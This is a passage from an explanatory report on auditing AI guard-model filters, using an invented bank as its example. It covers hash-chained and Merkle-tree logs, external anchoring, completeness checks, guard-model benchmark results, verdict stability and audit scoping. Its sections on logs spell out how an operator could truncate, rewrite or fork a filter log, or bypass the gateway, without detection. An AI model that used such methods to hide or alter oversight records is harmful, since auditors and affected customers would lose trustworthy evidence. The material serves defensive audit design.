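Suppose an employee wants the second reply to look harmless and changes its score from 75 to 45. An auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 762, but the log has 792. The employee could replace 792 with 762, but the third fingerprint would then come out as 346 instead of 556. Each fingerprint the employee corrects moves the mismatch to the next entry.

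If the employee deletes entry three instead, the auditor finds nothing wrong, because fingerprints 531 and 792 are both correct and the log contains no trace of a third entry. Security researchers call this truncation, and deleting the last thousand entries would be just as hard to detect.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that filters what an AI assistant can see of a shared computer screen and records its decisions in a hash chain. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that its verification function detects edited and reordered entries but accepts a list with the end cut off, and even an empty list. A company with such a log could delete the most recent month of entries, run the check and truthfully report that the log had passed.

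Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain on its own by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because each entry holds only its predecessor's fingerprint and no later entry holds the last one's. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions they chose. An employee who hides an incident minutes after it happens is tampering with the end of the log, where the chain detected nothing.

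### When the operator can rewrite everything

The employee could instead change 75 to 45 and then recalculate every later fingerprint. The new chain of 531, 762, 346 passes. SHA-256 is public and fast, so redoing a month of the bank's entries would take an ordinary computer minutes at most. A hash chain therefore protects against someone who can alter part of the log, but not against someone who controls all of it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) excludes this case from the guarantees of PunkGo, a logging system for AI agents on personal computers. Anyone with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the fingerprints.

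The bank can sign its fingerprints, so that an intruder who breaks into the database but not the system holding the signing key cannot forge them. Signing does little when the bank itself is under suspicion, because the bank can also sign a rewritten chain.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) gives a partial solution. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a second, trusted machine. After each entry, the logging machine replaces its key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over the machine at noon cannot forge the morning's entries. The trusted machine can still derive every key from the first one and check the whole log. If a bank under audit used this method, the trusted machine would have to belong to someone other than the bank.

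Schneier and Kelsey also set out limits that no later system has removed. Nothing protects the entries a machine writes after an attacker takes it over. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Prevention requires storage that physically cannot be overwritten, and their examples were a writable CD-ROM and a paper printout. Companies now use write-once disks or write-once cloud storage, which is one of the options US broker-dealers have for keeping their business records.

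The remaining safeguard is anchoring, which means giving a fingerprint to someone outside the bank. Suppose the bank had sent the number 556 to its auditor on the evening of 12 March. Neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 346, nor the truncated one, which ends in 792, would match it. One short number a day lets the auditor detect changes to any earlier entry without learning anything about customers. The bank can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor without being detected, so anchoring once a day leaves it up to a day in which to tamper.

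Anchoring also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each side. Both versions are valid chains, so examining either one alone reveals nothing. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the configuration with outside anchors detected such forks, and it detected all ten. They compare several kinds of anchor:

| Where the fingerprint goes | What the check relies on | What both sides must agree on first | Cost per event |
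|---|---|---|---|
| To the other side, as a signed copy | The signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible |
| A transparency log (a shared log that can prove its own history) | The log's operator | Which log | Low |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | The network staying available | Nothing | Medium |

Agent Flight Recorder anchors its records on a blockchain. With one anchor for every 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They measured the computing work but assumed the prices. The invented bank runs two checks on each of its million monthly requests, so it would pay about $46 a month on the secondary network or $138,000 on the main one. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with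 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Most of the extra bytes come from a more detailed event format, and the cryptography adds only 36. Most of the workload was synthetic, but even if recording took ten times as long, it would add less than half a millisecond to a check, and the bank's guard model already takes 200 milliseconds.

A blockchain is still more than this bank needs. It is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and have not already agreed on a neutral third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the auditor is known in advance.

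*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between AI agents and their tools, checks each tool call against a signed authorisation and logs the decision in a hash chain. Racioppi plans to anchor the chain with qualified timestamps, which come from providers supervised by EU member states, because European law presumes that data under such a timestamp is unaltered. A party who disputes the log in court therefore has to show otherwise. The proxy is still being built, and the paper reports targets instead of measurements. For example, in 95% of calls the proxy should add no more than 5% of a typical tool call's running time. Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp.

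### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Hash chains are inefficient when an auditor wants to check only one entry. To connect the reply of 12 March to a fingerprint published on 31 March, the auditor has to recalculate every hash in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that with a hash chain, proving one random event in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype arranged the hashes in a tree and needed only three kilobytes.

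The structure is a Merkle tree, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes how to build one. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the tree head. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the head.

With four entries, the bottom row holds hashes A, B, C and D. The next row holds AB, the hash of A and B together, and CD, the hash of C and D. The head is the hash of AB and CD. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the head that the bank published earlier. A match shows that the entry was in the log when the bank published that head, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different entry produce the same result.

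Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 entries. This is the expected size, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴.

The customer's lawyer could therefore check the record of her reply on a laptop without reading anyone else's conversation. The lawyer would still need the entry itself. If the bank has lost it, the tree head shows that a log existed but cannot be used to recover the entry.

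The best-known use of this idea is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, so a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter their certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. A log's operator can prove that a certificate is included and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone who kept yesterday's tree head can use the second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, to detect truncation or rewriting.

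Certificate Transparency logs benefit from many readers with a reason to check them, since any website owner can search for certificates issued in the site's name. A bank's filter log is private, so it lacks these readers. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will audit an entry, tampering with it will go undiscovered, and conclude that a tamper-evident log requires frequent auditing. The tree heads a bank emails to its auditor every night are good evidence of its honesty, but that evidence remains untested if the auditor never asks for a proof.

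### Entries that the software never wrote

A chain or tree of fingerprints covers only the entries that reached the log. If the guard model allows a reply and the database crashes before storing the decision, that decision will be missing from the log, but every fingerprint will still be correct.

The strictest remedy is to withhold the decision until the entry is safely on disk. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a program that decides whether AI agents may make particular tool calls. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw ran it 70 times, and in most runs deliberately crashed, froze, slowed or filled up one of the components. The test clients sent 155,946 requests and kept their own list of the answers. Every decision a client received was in the chain exactly once.

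Shaw then weakened the system by letting the database confirm an entry before it reached the disk, a standard setting that improves speed. In five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, and the losses were discovered only because the clients had kept their own lists.

This is good evidence about accidents but not about dishonest operators, because Shaw assumed an honest one. It comes from one laptop, and the same person built the system and the checker. Oathpost protects against missing entries only if the customer chooses the strict setting. By default, when an agent gets no decision, the tool call goes ahead and the agent's software writes a "gap marker" to record that the call ran unchecked.

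The strict design also leaves extra entries. In Shaw's runs, the chain included 287 requests for which the client never got an answer, and 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit at which a real client would have given up. The chain therefore records decisions, and some of the actions it lists as allowed may never have happened. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for such evidence, keeps separate records for the decision, the instruction sent, its execution and its observed effect. Missing or conflicting evidence at any stage stays visible and does not count as a pass.

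Waiting for entries to reach the disk is slow. Oathpost could sustain about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the same trade-off in RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that returns a signed receipt for each decision showing whether the entry had reached the disk. It handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting and about 242 when it waited for every entry to be written, while the median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding parallel workers did not help, because entries must join the chain one at a time.

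Beshane's paper replaces an earlier one on RuntimeGuard-AI and says that the released prototype did not reproduce the earlier performance claims. The PerceptFence paper still cites that earlier version as the kind of layer that could make PerceptFence's log durable. A bank considering such designs should ask for measurements from the software it would run.

This bank runs two million checks a month, an average of less than one a second, so speed is no reason for it to avoid the strict design. Availability might be a reason. When Shaw filled the log's disk, Oathpost refused every request until someone freed space. As with a filter outage, the bank could reasonably let its mortgage assistant fail open and write a gap marker, provided somebody counts the markers.

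### Counting from outside the log

An internet-standards draft that Shaw cites points out that nobody can tell from the records alone whether some actions went unrecorded. Checking this requires a second source that counted the same events.

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing entries. If entry 4,417 is followed by 4,419, an entry is missing, and Beshane's software refuses to open a log with such a gap. But if the filter numbers its own entries, switching it off for a day leaves no gap, because the numbering resumes where it stopped. The bank's gateway should therefore number each request before it calls the filter.

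Numbering the entries doesn't reveal whether the last ones are missing, because a log that stops at 4,417 has no gap. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry, so a log without one looks suspicious. The bank could write a closing entry every midnight with the day's total and send it to the auditor along with the fingerprint.

The gateway can also keep its own count. Suppose it delivered 1,000,000 replies in March and the filter's log holds 985,000 output checks. Then 15,000 replies either weren't checked or had checks that weren't logged, and the bank can use their identifiers to find out whether they all date from the same afternoon. The bank should compare identifiers as well as totals, because duplicates can hide missing records. When Shaw crashed one component, 65 calls ended up with both a decision and a gap marker, so adding the two kinds of record together would have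 counted those calls twice.

A gateway counts only the traffic that passes through it, and a developer with a separate password for the language model can go around it. Racioppi's design closes that route by having the tool servers refuse any connection that does not come from the proxy, which is a much stronger safeguard than a written rule against bypassing. The operator's own staff configure the proxy and could still open a second route, so Racioppi goes too far in claiming that an auditor could verify completeness without trusting the operator. Racioppi's planned test is more convincing. While someone deliberately restarts the proxy, the test would compare the calls that the tool servers received with the calls in the log and treat any difference as a defect.

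Bills from other companies help show whether the record is complete, because the bank cannot alter them. If the bank rents its main language model, the provider bills it for usage. Suppose the March bill covers 1,060,000 calls and the gateway recorded 1,000,000. Retries and engineers' tests may explain the other 60,000, or an application may be bypassing the gateway and its filter. If another company hosts the guard model, its bill gives a separate count of the checks. Bills can reveal that the filter was off for half a month, but a gap of three entries would be too small to distinguish from retries.

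A bank that runs its guard model on its own servers has no such bill. Network records are a partial substitute because they show how much data passed between the gateway and the guard model's server each hour. An hour with normal customer traffic and no data to the guard model is hard to explain innocently. But one network connection can carry many requests, so these records rarely give an exact count. They are also kept by the bank's own staff.

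### Who holds the keys and writes the entries

An entry can be false even if it is complete, chained, signed and anchored. If the bank's software logs a crashed check as "allow", a hash chain preserves the mistake. Beshane likewise notes that a valid signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the policy check ran.

Every guarantee in these designs depends on an assumption about who controls the keys and the program that writes the entries. Beshane assumes that nobody has compromised the signing key or replaced the software, and acknowledges that whoever holds the key can leave out entries that the software has not yet sealed into a tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace. For future work, they suggest running the gateway inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed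 part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway was an unmodified, published version. This would not help if the published version had a bug that logged crashes as "allow".

A bank's compliance officer could reasonably argue that ordinary access controls are enough, because few employees can edit the log, the system records who they are, and auditors have accepted such arrangements for decades. Most firms will never be accused of forging their filter logs, and keys and chains need staff who know how to maintain them. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built one of the more elaborate systems, accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit. Shaw's losses came from a database setting, not forgery, and a firm worried about that kind of loss should start by comparing counts.

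Access controls cannot prove that a log is unaltered when the people in doubt are the ones who administer them. An administrator who can grant permission to edit the log can usually also edit the record of who had permission. In a dispute with a customer or a regulator, the bank as a whole has an interest in the outcome, so a list of its trusted employees won't reassure the other side. The cheapest remedy, and one of the most effective, is for the bank to email a tree head and a count of entries to its outside auditor every night. This needs no blockchain and hardly any new software, and if an employee later alters the March entries, the log will no longer match the tree heads the auditor holds. The bank should start before there is a dispute, because a tree head sent in June cannot show whether anyone altered the March entries in April.

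## How reliable guard models' verdicts are in experiments

An unaltered log can still contain wrong verdicts. The main published evidence on how often guard models are wrong comes from experiments in which researchers run them on test items that people or other models have already labelled.

### The headline score and the usable one

In December 2024, Padhi and colleagues reported testing nine guard models on a pool of public test sets containing harmful and harmless prompts and replies. The larger of their two Granite Guardian models, both of which IBM has since replaced, had eight billion parameters and an AUC of 0.871. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 73.5% of the harmful items (its recall, R), and 78.1% of the items it flagged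 were harmful (its precision, P). Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which here is 0.758.

The results in the appendix are less favorable. For each model, Padhi and colleagues fixed the share of harmless items it could flag and measured how many harmful ones it still caught.

| Model | Recall at the default setting | Recall at 10% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
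|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 73.5% | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 74.7% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 53.3% | 61.7% | 22.4% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 29.5% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 4.9% |

For the invented bank, a 10% false positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms a month. Even a 1% rate is a lot for its review team, and at that rate Granite Guardian 8B caught only 29% of the harmful items. At its default setting, the model caught more than the 67.6% of harmful items it caught at a 10% false positive rate, so it must have flagged more than 10% of the harmless ones. Its precision implies about 14%. The bank's imaginary filter, which catches 90% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, would far outperform every model in the table.

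The ranking also changes at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller Granite Guardian, which has the highest default recall of all nine models, drops to second-lowest, and Llama Guard 3 8B does best. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues more generally that averages such as AUC can hide poor performance at very low false positive rates, and that researchers should assess a model at the threshold where it will run.

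Guard models that reason before answering can leave an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one such model gave 99.8% of items a score at zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The choice of harmless test items also affects the measured false positive rate. Padhi and colleagues included harmless requests that sound dangerous. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a guard that scores a reply while the main model is still writing it. It used five sets of ordinary material, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises, and found average false positive rates of 0.01% and 0.04%. Mortgage customers' messages about debt, divorce and despair are unlikely to resemble the test items in either paper.

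### Current models and policies they have not met before

The newest side-by-side comparison comes from *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the American bank Capital One. It describes a guard model that receives a list of written policies with each message and returns a verdict on each policy. The researchers tested it against other current models on five public benchmarks and on policies from 20 categories kept out of its training. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the "violation" and "compliance" labels.

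| Model | Public benchmarks: average | Public benchmarks: lowest to highest | New policies | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low reasoning effort | 91.2 | 85.1 to 100 | 86.7 | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high reasoning effort | 82.8 | 73.9 to 96.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 90.8 | 83.6 to 99.8 | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model | 90.6 | 83.8 to 99.8 | 88.8 | 3.9 s |
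| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 84.0 | 78.9 to 88.2 | 79.6 | 2.3 s |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 58.2 to 93.2 | 77.5 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.8 | 59.1 to 88.8 | 73.7 | 0.8 s |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 51.7 | 39.0 to 73.7 | 71.2 | 1.3 s |

Models that read a policy at run time did better than older ones with built-in categories, and a model with no special training as a guard scored highest on new policies. More reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-safeguard from low to high, its score on new policies fell by nine points and the average wait rose from eight seconds to over a minute. AdaGuard's training runs show that reasoning can introduce errors as well as correct them. Near the end of training, when the model chose to reason, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a right one wrong in about 17%.

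The perfect score of 100 comes from HarmBench. The version Padhi and colleagues used contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 100.

AdaGuard's 88.2 was calculated by counting each message once, however many policies applied, so a model could get the message right while naming the wrong policy. When each policy was scored separately, AdaGuard's F1 was 80.1. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also split the cases by difficulty, using agreement among three other models as a guide. AdaGuard scored 90.0 on the easy cases and 63.5 on the hard ones. A bank would mostly need help with hard cases, such as deciding whether "most people in your position choose fifteen years" is advice.

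The experiment covers only users' messages, but the bank's advice rule applies to the assistant's replies. People checked the quality of the labels, but the new policies came from the same synthetic pipeline as the training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues accept that the natural next step is to test on policies from a live deployment. The table also doesn't show whether current models have overcome the weakness in the 2024 results, because recall at a 1% false positive rate can't be calculated from F1.

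### Rules from particular industries

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark from more than 150 published policies in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. (It is separate from the much larger PolyGuard training set.) A software agent collected the policies, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them. For each rule, language models with few safeguards wrote examples that broke it, and the researchers then had matching examples written that covered the same topic but complied, so a filter can't do well on these pairs by reacting to the topic alone. The benchmark has over 100,000 items, about half of them violations.

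They tested 19 guard models. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guard model | Finance | EU data protection | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 78.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 64.1 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
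| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Scores vary enormously, and a model's score in one domain is a poor guide to its score in another. Llama Guard 4 would look like a sound choice to someone who read only the cybersecurity column. Azure scored zero in finance, presumably because Microsoft built the product to detect other things, such as violence. A bank that assumed it covered finance would have a serious fault in its controls, even though the product itself is not faulty.

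Some middling scores are worse than they appear. If half the items are violations, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of about 67. Llama Guard 2's F1 in finance is lower, at 64.6. Combined with its recall of 82.8%, that score implies that only about 53% of the items it flagged were real violations.

Most of the models erred towards letting violations through. In the social media domain, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also did not predict resistance to attack. Kang and colleagues made adversarial versions of violations that five of the strongest models had all caught. WildGuard missed about 20% of these versions, and the larger Granite Guardian missed about 93%.

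Even the finance results are only loosely relevant to the mortgage assistant, because they cover fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, while the bank's rule is about recommending a loan term. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the source policies are Western.

### An enterprise filter on its maker's own test

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) report on a commercial product for businesses from their company, FutureAGI. It has a separately trained component for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions). On text, Protect had the highest accuracy for all four. On privacy, the risk closest to a bank's concerns, its F1 for violations was 74.7, against 66.1 for GPT-4.1, 57.7 for WildGuard and 55.0 for Llama Guard 4. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher F1 for toxic items,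 at 83.4 against Protect's 82.7.

The comparison deserves less weight because its procedure favours Protect, even if nobody intended it to. FutureAGI built the test set, used it to choose the best of four versions of each component, and then compared the chosen versions with competitors on the text part of the same set.

The labels are a deeper problem. Avinash and colleagues found many of the original labels crude, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose new ones and checked samples themselves. Gemini disagreed with about 21% of the original labels. Among the text items, it changed 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and 341 the other way. The new labels may well be better, but if careful relabelling can change a fifth of the labels, a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence that one guard model is better than another.

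The toxicity results also show why an auditor should distrust plain accuracy. Llama Guard 4 was right on 90.6% of the text items, but a filter that passed every item would have been right on 92.6%, because only 446 of the 6,007 items were violations. Llama Guard 4's F1 for violations was 37.6.

### Running the same item twice

An auditor who replays a check will want the same verdict the bank got in March. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested whether verdicts repeat, using four general-purpose language models as judges. The judges decided whether each of 320 machine-written texts for human resources departments followed its instructions, such as staying under 200 words or keeping a constructive tone. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, for 115,200 judgments in all.

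The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. The lowest agreement was 88.6%, for the smallest judge on a rule that combined several requirements. The stated reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala grouped the justifications by meaning and measured how often a judge gave its most common one. That share was as low as 19% for a word limit, because the judge kept reaching the same verdict while reporting different word counts. For tone and style it ranged from 35% to 83%, though the strict matching may have counted some rewordings as different reasons.

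A guard model's written explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it reached a verdict, even if it reaches the same verdict every time. In Protect, for example, the software acts as soon as the label appears, typically after 65 milliseconds for text, and the explanation reaches the log about half a second later. Shergadwala sensibly proposes using ordinary code to check anything it can check exactly, such as a word count, and keeping language models for questions of meaning. Consistent verdicts also aren't necessarily accurate, since a judge that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.

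Reruns agree less on harder material. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had LLM judges decide whether AI agents had broken a written safety policy, and deliberately included many cases on which human labels differ. With identical instructions at temperature zero, the rate of disagreement between pairs of runs ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

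### Rewording the policy

In their main experiment, Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including its scope and exceptions, and had to agree on all of them. After the researchers subtracted the disagreement already seen between plain reruns, rewording changed 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, which could be chance, about 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku, and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most disruptive edit for DeepSeek was moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front, which changed 9.1% of its verdicts. Even in clear cases, 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts changed after the same subtraction.

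A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes, so this weakness may shrink as judges improve. The judges do take the policy into account. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but most went from "safe" to "unsafe", which random variation wouldn't explain. The bank should therefore record its policy version in the log, not in the guard model's instructions.

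In 153 of 735 comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash's answer under the reworded policy was malformed, and software could not read it. On a live system, each of these would be a filter failure.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that the way the instructions describe the judge has a similar effect. Prompts that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced more "harmful" verdicts than prompts with equivalent descriptions. The experiment had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so it cannot show which wording was better. For the bank, this means that an engineer who rewords the criterion changes the control, even if the policy stays the same.

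### Changing the version or the server

Upgrades can make a guard model worse at a particular task. Kang and colleagues tested successive versions of Llama Guard on Instagram's content rules, and average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. But on their EU data-protection items, recall was 60.2% for Llama Guard 2, 24.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 3.4% for Llama Guard 4. A company that used version 2 for data protection and upgraded to version 4 because of the Instagram average would have lost nearly all of its ability to detect violations.

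The same model can give different answers on a different machine. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and ran each under different serving conditions. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the numerical format and on how the software groups the work. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave results that were identical to the last digit. At full precision, changing how many texts the computer processed together changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In a shorter number format that saves memory and time, the same change shifted one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points.

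Kasa and colleagues also measured how many labels change when a model is moved from a graphics processor at full precision to an ordinary processor with 8-bit numbers, a common way to cut costs. Classifiers built on BERT, an older design with a dedicated output for each label, changed about 0.3% of their labels. Models that predict the label as the next word, as a yes/no guard model does, changed about 2%. Models that compare how likely the whole text is under each label changed 5.6% on average and 39% in the worst case.

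With one form of 8-bit arithmetic, a text's label could depend on which other texts the computer processed at the same time. A bank using it might block one customer's message partly because of other people's messages. Calculating the scale for the 8-bit numbers in advance removes the effect.

The researchers prove a simple limit on how far such shifts can reach. Let m be the gap between the probabilities of the two leading labels, and let TV be half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities. The label cannot change if

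m > 2 × TV

If a guard model assigns a probability of 0.75 to "yes" and 0.25 to "no", the margin m is 0.5. If a new server changes these probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and the label stays "yes" because m is more than twice the TV. But the guarantee covers only the label. The hypothetical bank blocks scores above 0.9 and sends lower ones to a reviewer, so a shift from 0.88 to 0.91 would turn a review into a block even though the label stayed the same.

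These classifiers were much smaller than real guard models and sorted film reviews, news and emotions, so the percentages may not carry over. But the mechanism is general enough that an auditor who replays March's checks on different hardware should expect some scores to change, and should not treat every difference as a sign of tampering.

### Whether 0.9 means nine times in ten

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the items it scores at 0.9 really are violations. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence and compute

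ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of items in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident about a hundred items and right about seventy, that group has a gap of 0.2.

Published results vary widely. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard model that returns only a label, and 0.015 after the researchers rescaled all its scores with a single parameter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the best of the models it compares. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), researchers retrained several guard models to give steadier answers when a text is reworded. This cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but under one version of the method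 the average ECE across all models was still 0.287. Kang and colleagues avoided score-based measures, partly because they saw no clear evidence that guard models' probabilities are calibrated.

A low ECE can also mislead, because ECE weights each group's error by the group's size. On the bank's traffic, nearly every message would be harmless and score close to zero, so the average error would be tiny even if the scores between 0.5 and 0.9, which send a case to a reviewer, were badly wrong. Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Scores that are right on a test where half the items are violations will be far too high on traffic where one in a thousand is.

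### Other languages and long conversations

Most of these experiments used English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares the effects of translating instructions and rewording them in English. Rewording barely changed the verdicts of general-purpose models, and for every guard whose verdicts changed at all, translation changed more of them than rewording did. Two specialised guards were two to three times as sensitive to translation as to rewording. Good results in English therefore do not show that a filter works for the bank's customers who write in Polish or Urdu.

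Evidence on how reliably guard models judge conversations is encouraging but limited. Kang and colleagues compared single statements and requests with dialogues in which the user's purpose emerges gradually. Of the 14 models that performed well enough to compare, 12 did better on the dialogues in code generation and 13 in cybersecurity, probably because the extra context made the purpose clearer. But the study compared only formats, so it doesn't show how the models perform late in a long conversation. Training data for conversations may also be weak. In the first round of human labelling for Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues kept only the opening message of each conversation.

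### What a published score leaves out

None of these experiments used the bank's customers, its advice rule or its rate of violations. That matters more than any flaw in a particular benchmark, because accuracy varied whenever researchers changed one of these conditions. The ranking of models can also change. When Weng and colleagues switched to a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the judge least affected by rewording to the most affected of the original four.

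Leading on five benchmarks is a reasonable basis for shortlisting a guard model, and published scores are even better for ruling models out, but they don't show that the filter worked at the bank in March. Precision measured where half the items are violations cannot carry over to traffic where almost none are, and no benchmark here contains a customer asking whether to shorten a mortgage. The bank needs people to label a sample of its own conversations under its own rule. It then has to run the guard model on them with the live criterion, threshold and server, and repeat the test whenever one of those changes.

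## How an auditor tests a safety filter

An auditor has to use the bank's own records to find out whether its filter worked in March, and most of the work is reading conversations. Violations are rare, so reading is slow, and the ones the filter missed are somewhere among the 989,110 requests it did not flag.

### What to settle before the audit starts

The auditor first needs criteria, which are written standards for judging the filter. "Was the filter effective?" is too vague to audit, so the criteria need to be specific, such as "Did the filter catch at least 75% of violations, and did staff close every flagged case within five working days?" The bank should agree to these figures before anyone looks at March's data, because afterwards it could be tempted to choose a target that the filter had already met.

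The scope sets which applications, rules, dates and parts of the organisation the audit covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from testing one component in isolation. The paper covers companies that develop the most capable AI models, but the warning applies equally to a bank whose guard model does well in tests while one of its applications bypasses the gateway.

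The auditor also needs access to the filter's events, the stored text, the approvals, the guard model and the staff who run it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read especially sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. These restrictions would suit customers' conversations about subjects such as debt and divorce.

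To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the company. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between the auditor and the company. Verma and colleagues add that companies should change their outside auditors periodically, and point out that the EU's AI Act requires an external audit only for certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones. For most filters, the company therefore decides whether to invite an auditor and usually pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

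A competent audit team is hard to assemble because it needs a statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows mortgage rules. An engineer is poorly placed to judge whether "most people in your position choose fifteen years" amounts to advice. Small audit firms can subcontract or form a consortium.

A second auditor should be able to reproduce the results, so the first has to keep the code, the list of sampled requests, the random seed used to select them, the version of every model and each reviewer's labels.

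### Testing the design, then the operation

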